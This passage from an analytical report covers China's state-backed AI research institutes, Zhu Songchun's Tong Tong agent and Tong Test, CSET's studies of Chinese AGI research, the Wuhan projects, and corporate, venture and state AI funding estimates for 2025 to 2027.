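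The weaker companies' troubles may matter less to the 2030 question than their share prices suggest. Liang thinks far too many Chinese companies are building foundation models, duplicating work and spreading resources thin, and he expects three or four to remain. Alex Liu, an analyst at Bank of America, also expects the country's ten or more AI laboratories to consolidate. If impatient investors forced some to close, their chips and researchers could move to DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. China would then have fewer chances of finding an unexpected route to AGI, but its leading developer might be closer to the frontier.

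## State-backed research institutes

Research that may show nothing for years, such as DeepSeek's search for continual learning, seems to suit an organisation without shareholders. Chinese city governments and central ministries fund several such research institutes, whose directors need not worry about a share price or a rival's next release. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) has used this freedom most boldly by betting against the language models that all the leading companies build. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory and Pengcheng Laboratory have stayed much closer to the companies.

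### How the state sets up an institute

BIGAI opened in 2020 under the guidance of Beijing's Party committee and city government. The science and education ministries jointly backed it, and Peking and Tsinghua universities became its partners, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Its assignment was long-range basic research on "general intelligent agents" with people's core cognitive abilities. In October 2022 it began hosting China's only national key laboratory for general AI.

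Universities supply many of the institutes' people. Zhu Songchun runs both BIGAI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's founder and former director, is a vice dean of the same Peking institute, and Gao Wen, the director of Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, is also a Peking professor. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes BIGAI's operations as merged with those of AI centres at Peking and Tsinghua. It adds that BIGAI has recruited about 30 leading scientists educated at American and British universities and has premises for 1,000 staff, which is the building's capacity rather than a headcount.

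In return, the state expects the institutes to provide useful service as well as discoveries. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the American think tank IAPS, describes Shanghai AI Laboratory's main purpose as supporting the Chinese AI industry and contributing technical breakthroughs. Pengcheng, guided by the 2017 national AI plan, recruits scientists under state talent programmes (Jamestown Foundation's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC's AI Push*). BIGAI's director wants its work to serve government, business and ordinary households.

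The amount of state funding is harder to establish. CSET's researchers wrote in 2023 that measuring China's investment in alternative routes to AGI would be useful, but they had not attempted it. BIGAI's large building and national title suggest solid support, but they don't show whether its funding is a tenth or a thousandth of what DeepSeek raised this year.

### Zhu Songchun's case against language models

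Zhu ran a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 18 years before returning to China in 2020. In March 2023 he proposed to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body he belongs to, that China raise AGI to the level of a modern "two bombs, one satellite" (*AI proposals at Two Sessions AGI as Two Bombs One Satellite*). The phrase refers to the state programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite.

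CSET cites the comparison as a sign of BIGAI's importance. But Zhu was asking for that status for AGI, which implies that AGI did not yet have it. An advisory body cannot grant the status, and the 2026 five-year plan did not.

BIGAI chose from the start not to build very large language models, which Zhu considers the wrong method and too expensive. He calls them "big data, small task" systems because developers train them on trillions of tokens for the single task of predicting the next one. BIGAI works on the reverse, "small data, big task", where an agent has to handle many kinds of task after little experience, as a child does.

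Zhu labels the three parts of his design C, U and V. C is the cognitive architecture, which organises information and decisions. U covers abilities such as perception, language, movement and learning. V is a system of values, which gives the agent its tasks, as a user's instruction does for a chatbot. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Zhu's group, gives the example of a hungry monkey under a banana tree. Hunger creates the task of getting a banana. The monkey cannot jump two metres, so it climbs. It acts without instructions, and it needs some grasp of cause and effect to choose a method that works. BIGAI has written its own operating system, TongOS, and programming language, TongPL, for building agents of this kind.

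Zhu has held the same view of language models since ChatGPT appeared, though the models have changed a great deal. In remarks that CSET collected in January 2025, he listed a lack of mathematical reasoning among their faults. That objection no longer holds, because language models now solve research problems in mathematics. In July 2026, at his first World Artificial Intelligence Conference in seven years, Zhu acknowledged that the models had improved at dialogue and using tools but still saw an essential gap. He told Tencent Tech that piling up data and computing power was like giving a student stacks of exam papers in advance without teaching the student to think.

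Some of Zhu's other evidence is weak. In the written version of his speech, he says that AI has not yet reached industry on a large scale, which is hard to reconcile with China's heavy daily use of AI models. He also says this year's fall in technology shares confirms doubts he expressed in January 2025, but investors can overpay for a technology that works, as they did with the internet, a comparison Zhu makes himself.

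His better argument is that a system can be extremely useful without having goals of its own, and that making it more useful may never give it any. This matters for a forecast only if AGI is defined, as Zhu defines it, to require such goals. By Eddie Wu's standard, language models could reach AGI without them.

### Tong Tong and its test

BIGAI's main demonstration is Tong Tong, a simulated child whose world its developers have enlarged step by step. According to Zhu's account to the broadcaster CGTN, which Geopolitechs published, Tong Tong began at a desk with toys to pick up and stack. The developers then added a room where it could walk and turn somersaults, and later a three-bedroom flat with a washing machine, parents, grandparents and a younger brother called Tian Tian. Next they added a kindergarten and then a town, where Tong Tong had to go back and forth between the residents to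 find out who was responsible for an incident involving a cat.

#### How old is Tong Tong?

BIGAI describes Tong Tong's progress by comparing it to children of different ages. When it first showed the system in January 2024, it claimed that Tong Tong had the behaviour and abilities of a three- or four-year-old, according to the South China Morning Post's *World's first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist*. The Beijing Municipal Government (2024) gave the same age that May. In March 2025 Tong Tong 2.0 had reached five or six, but Global Times (2025) put the previous year's version at two or three, a year lower than the earlier reports, which made the improvement look larger.

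Tong Tong 3.0 appeared in March 2026, with upgrades to its spatial, cognitive and social abilities. Four months later, Tencent Tech still put only some of its abilities at the level of a five- or six-year-old. Taken at face value, this lack of change over a year means Tong Tong is not on course to reach adult-level abilities by 2030, though the age scale may be too coarse to show a year's progress.

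#### What the Tong Test measures

The ages come from the Tong Test, which BIGAI also designed ("Tong" is the first character of the Chinese word for "general"). Peng and colleagues argue that a test of general intelligence needs a world where an agent can move, handle objects and interact with others. They look for the three things Zhu asks of any AGI (an unlimited range of tasks, the ability to set its own tasks, and values to act on), as well as an understanding of cause and effect and a robotic or virtual body.

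They define a task formally as a pair, *T* = (φ_initial, φ_target). Each φ is a set of states of the world that count as equivalent for the purpose:

φ = {*s* | *f*ᵢ(*s*) = *t*ᵢ, for *i* = 1, …, *k*}

Here *s* is a complete state of the environment, each function *f*ᵢ describes one feature of it, and *t*ᵢ is the value that feature must have. If the task is to clear a table, one function could count the dirty cups on the table, with a target value of zero. Every state with no dirty cups on the table then counts as success, wherever the chairs are. Social tasks work the same way, except that the functions can also describe what somebody believes, such as where a grandmother thinks her glasses are.

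The definition is useful because a computer can vary the starting states and targets to produce new tasks without end. It does not specify how many tasks an agent must pass. Peng and colleagues reason that if *N* tasks are too few to make a system general, *N* + 1 must be too, so only an infinite range is enough. The same reasoning would prove that no finite number of grains makes a heap of sand. It is also a problem for their own test, because any actual trial is finite. BIGAI has described nearly 100 specialised tasks and more than 50 general ones, according to IAF's *AI child unveiled by award winning Chinese scientist in Beijing*.

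Ben Goertzel, who popularised the English term AGI, is sympathetic but cautious. He recommends treating such tests as "useful tools to play with" in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, and doubts that anyone can measure general intelligence as precisely as temperature. Another problem is that BIGAI wrote the definition, built the test around it and reported its own system's score. A language model that beat every five-year-old at reading, arithmetic and explaining jokes would still do badly on the test if it never started a task unprompted.

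#### What BIGAI has shown so far

TongSIM, the simulator, is the product that outsiders can check most easily. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes 115 indoor scenes, from flats and cafés to a medieval castle, and a continuous virtual city with schools, shops, hospitals and traffic. Professional designers laid out the original rooms, and software recombined them to make more. Tests range from finding a way through a building to running a household with others. The code is public, and researchers can connect their own AI models to the simulated bodies.

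TongSIM also shows that BIGAI makes some use of language models, which control the background characters together with fixed rules. This is sensible because language models are good at conversation, and it doesn't contradict Zhu, who objects to treating such models as AGI. However, it makes it harder to regard the two routes as entirely separate.

BIGAI has shown that Tong Tong can act on built-in values in worlds that BIGAI made, but a good simulator does not make Tong Tong a general agent. Success in another group's simulator or an unfamiliar kitchen would be stronger evidence, if BIGAI had not chosen the tasks and Tong Tong needed much less training than rival systems. In March 2026 BIGAI launched Tong Brain, software to connect its agents to robots. Tencent Tech, whose parent company builds language models, notes that Tong Tong does not yet support a working business, and leaves open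 whether Zhu's route is foresight or an academic bet. Basic research need not earn revenue, but without it Tong Tong has not been tested by customers, who quickly discover when a coding agent doesn't work.

### What the other institutes supply

BAAI built very large language models before most Chinese companies did. In June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, it announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. That ratio overstates the difference, because Wu Dao used only some of its parameters for each token. Still, the project gave Chinese researchers practice training models at a scale that few companies were then willing to pay for.

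Those researchers later proved more valuable than the model. Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, was a leading figure at BAAI. Tang co-wrote one of the 2021 papers in CSET's collection, on controlling what a language model writes, with Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot. Founders of two of China's four leading specialist developers were therefore working together on language models, in and around a university and a state institute, before the models had much of a market.

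Pengcheng Laboratory has mostly contributed computing power. In 2021 it worked with Huawei on PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters trained on Huawei's chips, and with Baidu on the larger model mentioned earlier. Training on domestic chips was useful preparation for the American export controls that followed. Pengcheng also started China Computing NET, which links computing centres in different cities so that researchers in one can use machines in another.

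Shanghai AI Laboratory develops the Intern models and runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating language models. Developers need tests that others accept to find out whether a new model is better than the last one, and no company can credibly run these for its competitors. According to IAPS, the laboratory's safety tests include SALAD-Bench, which checks among other things whether a model will help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons and whether it manipulates people, and FLAMES, which tests how well a model's answers fit human values.

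BAAI's safety work has been more diplomatic. It has held safety forums at its annual conference with speakers such as Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, and helps to organise the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint warnings about extreme risks. In 2025 China presented a network of existing institutions as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. People who expected AI to remain a modest tool would have little reason to worry about losing control of it, so BAAI's safety work is some evidence that its senior scientists take very capable AI seriously, though not that they are close to building it.

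### What 850 papers can show

CSET has done the most systematic work on whether China's institutes are really pursuing AGI. Its 2023 review, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, checked Chinese scientists' claims against their publications from 2018 to 2022.

CSET's researchers first listed a dozen problems that a general AI would have to solve, including memory, common-sense reasoning, learning from few examples and awareness of other minds. They searched Chinese and English databases for papers on these topics. A paper could earn two points from an expert's judgement and one each for its journal, funder, citations and downloads. The researchers then searched for other work by anyone who had written a paper with at least three points. After further searches and several rounds of pruning, they had 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors. Only 61 of the papers discussed AGI in general without working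 on a particular problem.

Every topic on the list had papers. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine. It also found that the work was concentrated in Beijing:

| Institution | Papers in the collection |
|---|---|
| Peking University | 153 |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 152 |
| Tsinghua University | 139 |
| University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 104 |
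| BIGAI | 39 |

CSET attributes 587 papers, or 70 per cent of the collection, to these five. That total is the sum of the five figures, so it counts some papers more than once, because researchers often belong to two of the institutions. Across the whole collection, 370 Chinese institutions averaged 3.9 papers each, which means the 850 papers were credited more than 1,400 times. The true share of the five Beijing institutions must be lower, perhaps much lower, though the papers are probably still concentrated there.

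A larger problem is inferring progress from papers. CSET's researchers searched for work on the precursors of AGI, set aside thousands of papers on routine subjects such as driverless cars, and still found a substantial collection. This shows that the research exists, but not what share of Chinese AI research it makes up. Without a matching search for the United States or Britain, it also cannot show that China does more of it. The topics are also broad, and CSET counted papers whether or not the researchers had AGI in mind. A scientist who improves a robot's navigation, for example, may have no interest in AGI.

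The number of papers also does not show whether any of the problems is nearly solved, since a field can produce as many papers when everyone is stuck as when it is about to succeed. Continual learning was among the topics in 2023, and three years later Liang Wenfeng told investors that nobody had a method that worked.

CSET's researchers acknowledge that outsiders cannot reproduce the expert judgements behind the selection, that states may keep important work secret, and that imitating human cognition may not be the fastest or most likely way to AGI. They also did not focus on large language models, where Chinese developers have since made their most visible advances.

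### Routes other than language models

For a second study, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, CSET collected statements by leading scientists and searched for papers published since 2021 that connected general AI with language models. It found 78 papers and discarded 15 as irrelevant. An expert reviewed the remaining 63 and chose 24 as good examples of work on the weaknesses of language models.

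The scientists propose several remedies. Huang Tiejun names three routes to general AI: models trained on masses of data, agents that learn by acting in an environment, and emulation of the brain. He expects AGI to need all three together. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is building a platform from spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons send brief pulses, as real neurons do, and the timing of the pulses carries information. Two of the academy's directors, Xu Bo and Pu Muming, want to replace the standard training method, which works backwards through the whole network to correct errors, with learning rules closer to biology. That might use far less computing power, which would help because China is short of chips.

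Few of these people reject language models as Zhu does. Tang Jie believes that a general AI will need experience of the world, but he also thinks the scaling of language models "still has a long way to go", and the company he co-founded sells them. Several of the 24 papers try to improve the technology that the critics supposedly want to leave behind, by adapting language models efficiently, writing better prompts or handling longer texts. Zhu is an author of six of the 24. The Chinese opposition to language models is real, but it looks smaller and more dependent on Zhu's group than the list first suggests.

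The Beijing city government has divided its attention in much the same way. Of the five items on technology in its 2023 measures on general AI, four concern large models and the fifth calls for "new paths" through embodied and brain-inspired systems.

#### Why CSET takes the alternatives seriously

CSET argues mainly that relying on one method is risky. American companies have invested almost entirely in language models, so if these stop improving, a country that has continued other research will have alternatives. Ideas from neuroscience have helped AI before, notably in the combination of deep learning and learning from rewards that produced AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) had already described the study of human cognition as part of a state-backed attempt to gain a "first-mover advantage".

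CSET also thinks the government can be more patient than investors, and cites solar panels, where early state support led to Chinese control of the world market. The comparison is not very close, because solar panels already worked when China began to subsidise them and only had to be made better and cheaper. Nobody has yet built a general AI from a cognitive architecture.

A third, political reason is that the state might prefer an AI with built-in values to a language model whose outputs are hard to control. Zhu has argued that models need values before anyone can trust them in important parts of the economy. CSET infers that these would be the Party's values, though Peng and colleagues write that an AGI should follow the values of human society, not those of particular people or organisations. CSET may well be right that officials would want the Party's values in practice, which would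 give them a motive to keep paying for Zhu's research even if language models worked better.

CSET's January 2025 argument is a good reason to monitor this research, but a much weaker reason to expect it to succeed soon. It has also lost some force since then, because language models have not stalled for lack of a "reasoning engine", as they were expected to. Their reasoning has kept improving, so the situation in which China's other research would matter most has not yet arisen.

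### The Wuhan projects

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), CSET's third study, describes Wuhan as a test bed where AI would run parts of the economy and society and become more intelligent by doing so. Two institutes in the same high-tech zone lead the work, and both have parent institutions in Beijing.

| | Wuhan AI Research | PKU-Wuhan Institute for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | December 2021 | November 2022 |
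| Parent | Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Peking University |
| Leading figure | Wang Jinqiao, director | Zhu Songchun, chief scientist |
| Main project | Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and other data | A "large-scale social simulator" |
| Planned or stated use | AI services for industry and science | City management and social policy |

The social simulator applies Tong Tong's principles to many simulated people. Each has values and needs, and the developers want to run millions together to see how a policy or rumour might spread. Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024 and said its uses included monitoring population flows and giving early warning of problems. China's main science funding body has since invited research on similar simulations.

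Hannas and colleagues expect a cycle in which the AI helps to govern the city, learns from what happens and governs better. If it worked, the system would gain continuous experience of a real society, which Zhu thinks language models lack. But most of the evidence comes from the institutes' websites, local newspapers and officials, who all have reasons to present Wuhan as a success. The study documents that 300 companies use the city's AI computing centre and that developers have completed a basic simulator, but it includes no measurements showing that Zidong Taichu or the simulator has become more general through contact with the city. A simulation of millions of people might also forecast traffic very well without being intelligent.

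The scale is also modest. The computing centre that hosts Zidong Taichu had 400 petaflops of capacity in September 2024. If that figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic normally used in AI training, it equals roughly 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny fraction of a large American cluster. Wuhan as a whole expected to have 75 times that capacity in 2025, but spread over centres with different owners. Zidong Taichu 3.0 reportedly has 100 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Size still matters for conventional large models like Zidong Taichu, though it might not for an approach that really needed little data.

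Hannas and colleagues ask the American government to monitor the project because China often tries out a policy in one city before extending it to the rest, which is a fair reason. If Wuhan becomes a national model, a system for managing cities will probably spread first, which could matter a great deal to their residents without bringing AGI any closer.

### A separate road or a support system?

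The institutes play both roles, but the evidence is much stronger for one than for the other. Zhipu's founder, OpenCompass and the models trained on Huawei's chips show the institutes' value to companies. Much of that value is in the past, because companies can now afford to train their own people and have overtaken the institutes at building models. Evaluation and safety testing are likely to last longer as public services, because people will always be suspicious of a company's own results.

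The institutes are sincerely pursuing a separate route to AGI, but their budget for it is unknown, and there is no independent evidence that it is ahead of language models in any general ability. BIGAI's mission is good evidence of what Zhu wants, because he has kept to it through four years when building chatbots would have been easier and more fashionable. Commitments that involve this kind of sacrifice are hard to find among the companies.

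BIGAI on its own adds little to the chance of AGI by 2030, unless it makes a sudden breakthrough. Companies will probably reach AGI before Zhu does if he is wrong about language models, and if he is right, China's best hope is a system that its own makers compare with a child of five or six. BIGAI's research is more likely to contribute through a company that borrows from it, perhaps by training a language-model agent in TongSIM. Liang and ByteDance's researchers are already looking for systems that learn from experience, and they have far more computing power than BIGAI.

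## Corporate spending, venture capital and state funds

BIGAI's budget is unknown, but listed companies must publish their spending, and investors and officials are usually willing to announce large sums. Evidence about AI funding in China is therefore plentiful, but very little of it concerns funding for AGI.

The totals are awkward to compare because sources convert currencies at rates from 6.7 to 7.3 yuan to the dollar, a difference of almost a tenth. All conversions from here on use 6.7, the rate in Alibaba's results for the September 2026 quarter.

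### How much the companies spend

In Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026), Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright estimated that Chinese companies would spend 932 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026, 103 per cent more than in 2025. They expect spending to grow 39 per cent in 2027, to about 1.3 trillion yuan.

Tian and Wright describe their sample as 13 listed firms: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, the three state telecoms operators, Huawei, Zhipu, MiniMax and four data-centre operators. Huawei, however, is not publicly traded. ByteDance, which is also unlisted, is missing from the sample, but Tian and Wright name it as the largest contributor to this year's growth, so the 932 billion yuan seems to cover at least 14 companies.

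The credit-rating agency Moody's reached a similar figure. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to raise their capital spending from $65 billion in 2025 to about $140 billion in 2026 and $165 billion in 2027. The companies it discusses are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. It expects the six largest American hyperscalers, which run the biggest cloud data centres, to spend more than $785 billion this year. Lee's *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* gives a lower estimate for China from the investment manager Capital Group.

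| Estimate, in billion yuan | Companies covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium, China | 13 firms and apparently ByteDance | 460 | 932 | 1,300 |
| Moody's, China | Leading technology companies | 435 | 940 | 1,105 |
| Capital Group, China | Leading technology companies | 380 | 790 | – |
| Moody's, United States | Six largest hyperscalers | – | Over 5,260 | Nearly 6,700 |
| Capital Group, United States | Major technology companies | 2,850 | 5,300 | – |

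Rhodium's Chinese total for 2026 is $139 billion. That is about 18 per cent of Moody's $785 billion for the six American firms, and within Rhodium's range of 15 to 20 per cent.

The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on the same uncertain number. Moody's cites a Bloomberg report from May that ByteDance might spend up to $70 billion in 2026, which would be half of Moody's Chinese total. Bloomberg's sources called the figure preliminary and said ByteDance could change it every quarter (The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion*, where the headline is in Singapore dollars). Earlier that month, Feng's (2026) *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* reported a much smaller plan, which The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* puts at just over 200 billion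 yuan, up from 160 billion. If Moody's counted the full $70 billion and ByteDance spends only $30 billion, the Chinese total falls to $100 billion, or 13 per cent of the American figure.

Chinese investment is probably catching up in relative terms. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cites an earlier Rhodium estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones in 2025. On Capital Group's figures, the ratio of American to Chinese investment fell only from 7.5 to 6.7, while the gap in dollars grew from $368 billion to $673 billion. The extra money lets American developers run experiments that Chinese developers cannot.

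### Alibaba and Tencent run short of cash

Free cash flow is roughly the cash a company has left from its business after paying for capital expenditure. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. In the next three months, Alibaba and Tencent alone had a combined free cash flow of about minus 104 billion yuan.

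| July to September 2026, in billion yuan | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 271.5 | 207.3 |
| Capex | 50.5 | 81.4 |
| Change in capex on the previous quarter | −25% | +54% |
| Cash from operations | 15.7 | 2.6 |
| Free cash flow | −34.5 | −69.1 |

Alibaba is well ahead of its plan to spend 380 billion yuan over three years. It spent 126 billion in the year to March 2026 and another 118 billion in the following six months. Not all of that went on cloud and AI hardware, but at this rate Alibaba would reach 380 billion in the spring of 2027, almost a year early. Few of the large sums in this debate have such a clear spending record.

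Alibaba's managers have become more cautious, however. The company raised about $10 billion from new shares in August, and its share price has fallen by about 40 per cent this year (The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*). On the November earnings call, Eddie Wu said the company might cut its capex and its target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, which it had announced only two months earlier. According to HK01's *阿里ADR早段升3.6% 季度資本性支出飆六成 管理層擬降支出目標*, he expects cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. A company that thought superintelligence was close and wanted to be first would probably accept losses for longer. Wu kept the target of $100 billion a year in cloud revenue from outside customers.

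Tencent's capital expenditure of 81.4 billion yuan was more than it spent in the whole of 2025 and far above the 55.4 billion that analysts had expected (UDN's *騰訊自由現金流負3,000億 AI 建設大增侵蝕資金*). This covers only part of what Tencent paid for computing, because it excludes advance payments for computing power, which Tencent counts as operating costs. Free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, and in The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc*, the company says it would have been plus 16.9 billion without the advance payments. Those payments therefore came to 86 billion yuan, more than the capital expenditure. am730's *騰訊第三季純利升0.8% 資本開支按年擴大逾5倍* shows how they reduced Tencent's cash from operations to almost nothing.

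Tencent's managers think its capital spending is now at its peak and expect it to stay around this level through 2027 and ease in 2028, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*. When analysts asked when AI products would turn a profit, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said nobody knew.

ByteDance doesn't publish accounts, but lenders evidently trust it. In September it asked banks outside mainland China for $20 billion and arranged a loan of $29.6 billion. The interest rate starts at 0.68 percentage points above a standard dollar benchmark, less than on its previous loan (The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia's second-largest in 2026*). With this loan and its 2025 profit of about $50 billion, ByteDance could pay for the $70 billion plan without selling shares. Bloomberg's sources said it had discussed spending $100 billion in 2027.

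### What capex leaves out

Spending on AI research is hard to separate from spending on other uses of computing. Tencent says its 86 billion yuan in advance payments covers computing to improve its Hunyuan models, serve WorkBuddy's users, run AI features in other Tencent products and supply outside cloud customers. WorkBuddy's users alone use more than 100 trillion tokens a day. Rhodium's total of 932 billion yuan also includes spending by three telecoms operators, which sell much of their computing power to other organisations. That total is therefore an upper limit on these companies' spending on hardware for AGI research, and the true figure may be a small fraction of it.

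Higher spending also does not necessarily buy much more computing. Feng's report links ByteDance's larger budget partly to the rising price of memory chips, and DeepSeek saw the price of an eight-chip Nvidia server rise by 27 per cent within four months. If all equipment prices had risen by 27 per cent over the year, the 103 per cent increase in spending in Rhodium's figures would buy only about 60 per cent more equipment.

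Moody's finds that buildings, cooling and land also cost much less per megawatt in China, and local governments offer tax breaks, quick permits and subsidised infrastructure. This helps explain why China had 28 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, more than half the American 52 gigawatts, although it was spending about a tenth as much. The other main reasons are that China built this capacity over many years and that it includes many ordinary data centres with no AI chips. The 28-gigawatt figure is uncertain. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 sites, counts just over 24 gigawatts, and notes that published estimates differ by a factor of 15.

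The other large omission from capex figures is rented chips. A company that rents chips, at home or abroad, records the rent as an operating cost, while the capex appears in the owner's accounts. Everlyn and colleagues found that the biggest user of Chinese data centres leases about a fifth of the country's capacity and publishes no annual report in the United States. That user is probably ByteDance. Renting abroad has also let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips that they could not import, though Washington moved to close that route in November. American capex figures omit leases too. According to Caixin Global, the six big American firms have signed data-centre leases worth about $1.2 trillion, most of which have yet to begin.

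### Venture capital

Investors also put money into younger companies, which the platform companies' capex doesn't include. PitchBook, which collects data on private investment, has tracked this funding for a decade. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) gives PitchBook's figures up to 12 April 2026.

| Year | Venture investment in Chinese AI, in billion dollars |
|---|---|
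| 2021 | 23.3 |
| 2022 | 12.1 |
| 2023 | 7.8 |
| 2024 | 11.0 |
| 2025 | 10.5 |
| 2026, to 12 April | 9.1 |

Investment fell by two-thirds in the two years after 2021 and had barely recovered by 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. Young companies suffered most, with early-stage deals dropping from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025. This reduced the chance that a small team with an unusual idea about general AI could find backers. In the first 15 weeks of 2026, investors committed almost as much as in all of 2025.

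Other totals for early 2026 are much higher. Lee reports that Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan, or about $16.4 billion, in the first quarter. Beijing's AI sector raised over 95 billion yuan in the first half of the year, over 30 per cent of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). That implies a national total of roughly 300 billion yuan, or $45 billion.

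The totals differ partly because DeepSeek closed its first round in June, well after PitchBook's cut-off, and partly because the sources define investment differently. PitchBook treats a stock-market listing as an exit, when venture investors can cash out, and excludes the proceeds from its series. Zhipu, MiniMax and two chip designers raised $2.4 billion from their Hong Kong listings over eight days in January. If the start-up total includes that money, it accounts for about a third of the gap between $16.4 billion and $9.1 billion. The rest presumably comes from wider definitions of AI and from deals that PitchBook missed or could not value.

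PitchBook defines AI broadly. Its largest Chinese AI deal since 2023 is a $2 billion round for Rokid, which makes augmented-reality glasses, and the second-largest went to the electric-car maker Avatr. The Rokid round alone accounts for more than a fifth of the 2026 figure. Moonshot and StepFun, the two general-model developers among this year's largest deals, raised less than $1.3 billion between them. PitchBook's record of a $700 million investment in DeepSeek in August 2025 also looks doubtful, because DeepSeek reportedly took no outside money until 2026.

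Funding for the specialist developers is the most relevant figure for AGI. According to Huxiu's summary of the Rhodium report, Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026, including share sales. The 2026 total is about twenty times the 2025 total and excludes DeepSeek's second round in October.

#### Where "23 times" comes from

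Articles about the Chinese funding gap often cite private AI investment of $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. Lee traces both figures, which are for 2025, to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. They cover only private investment, so they exclude government spending and Alibaba's spending on its own data centres.

In *China's AI financing gap*, an article about $139 billion of Chinese capex, Stan (2026) uses the $12.4 billion as evidence that finance is thin. Both figures may be right, but the ratio of 23 to 1 applies only to the kind of funding counted in the $12.4 billion. For capex, the ratio is between five and seven to one.

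The Stanford figure is also out of date, since the four specialist developers raised $26.7 billion by August, more than twice the index's 2025 figure for all of China. American companies are raising money faster too. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion, still more than ten times Lee's total for all Chinese AI start-ups.

China has not always been so far behind in AI investment. In 2017, the year of its national AI plan, it attracted 48 per cent of the world's equity investment in AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). More money has also not translated directly into better models. The same Stanford index that reported the 23-to-1 gap put the best Chinese model only 2.7 per cent behind the best American one in March. Either Chinese developers use money far more efficiently, or following is much cheaper than leading. In the second case, the efficiency would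 disappear once a Chinese company had to find the next step by itself.

### State money: announced, committed and spent

Chinese state funding for AI comes with very large numbers attached, and most of them do not measure spending.

| Programme | Amount, in billion yuan | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Industry Investment Fund, 2025 | 60 | Size of the fund, to invest over many years |
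| National venture capital guidance fund, 2025 | 100 | Size of the fund; officials hope it will attract 1,000 |
| All government guidance funds, to the end of 2024 | 7,700 | Committed capital for every industry, not all paid in |
| Bank of China's AI programme, 2025 | 1,000 | Financing promised over five years |
| National data-centre network | 2,000 | Projected investment from all sources over five years |

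The national AI fund is the most specific of these. Wang writes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that two ministries set it up in January 2025, days after the United States tightened its chip controls, to back young companies in fields from computing and data to robots and driverless cars. Part of its money came from the third phase of the state's semiconductor fund, so adding the two together double-counts that part. The fund would cover little more than three weeks of this year's corporate capital spending. Its two known investments in DeepSeek total about 2 billion yuan, or 3 per cent of its capital.

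Guidance funds are pools of government money meant to draw private investors into industries the state favours. Wang warns that the 7.7 trillion yuan is the registered capital of 2,178 funds, some of which finance infrastructure. Registered capital is money that investors have pledged but not necessarily paid in. Without the infrastructure funds, the figure is 6.4 trillion yuan. Between 2000 and 2023, nearly a quarter of guidance-fund money went to AI-related firms, a broad category that includes chipmakers. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* gives a figure of $912 billion over a decade, but this too covers strategic industries in general.

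Bank of China, a large state-owned bank, promised a trillion yuan to companies throughout the AI supply chain. Banks mostly lend, and borrowers have to repay, so the programme is more useful to a data-centre owner with steady rental income than to a laboratory whose main experiment may fail.

Bloomberg reported the two-trillion-yuan data-centre plan in June 2026, saying that Beijing was preparing a national network in which at least 80 per cent of the chips would be Chinese. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had given the same number in January 2025, as a projection of the total investment that new guidelines would bring about, not a state budget. It averages 400 billion yuan a year, less than half of what Rhodium expects companies to spend in 2026, and some of the companies' spending may well count towards it.

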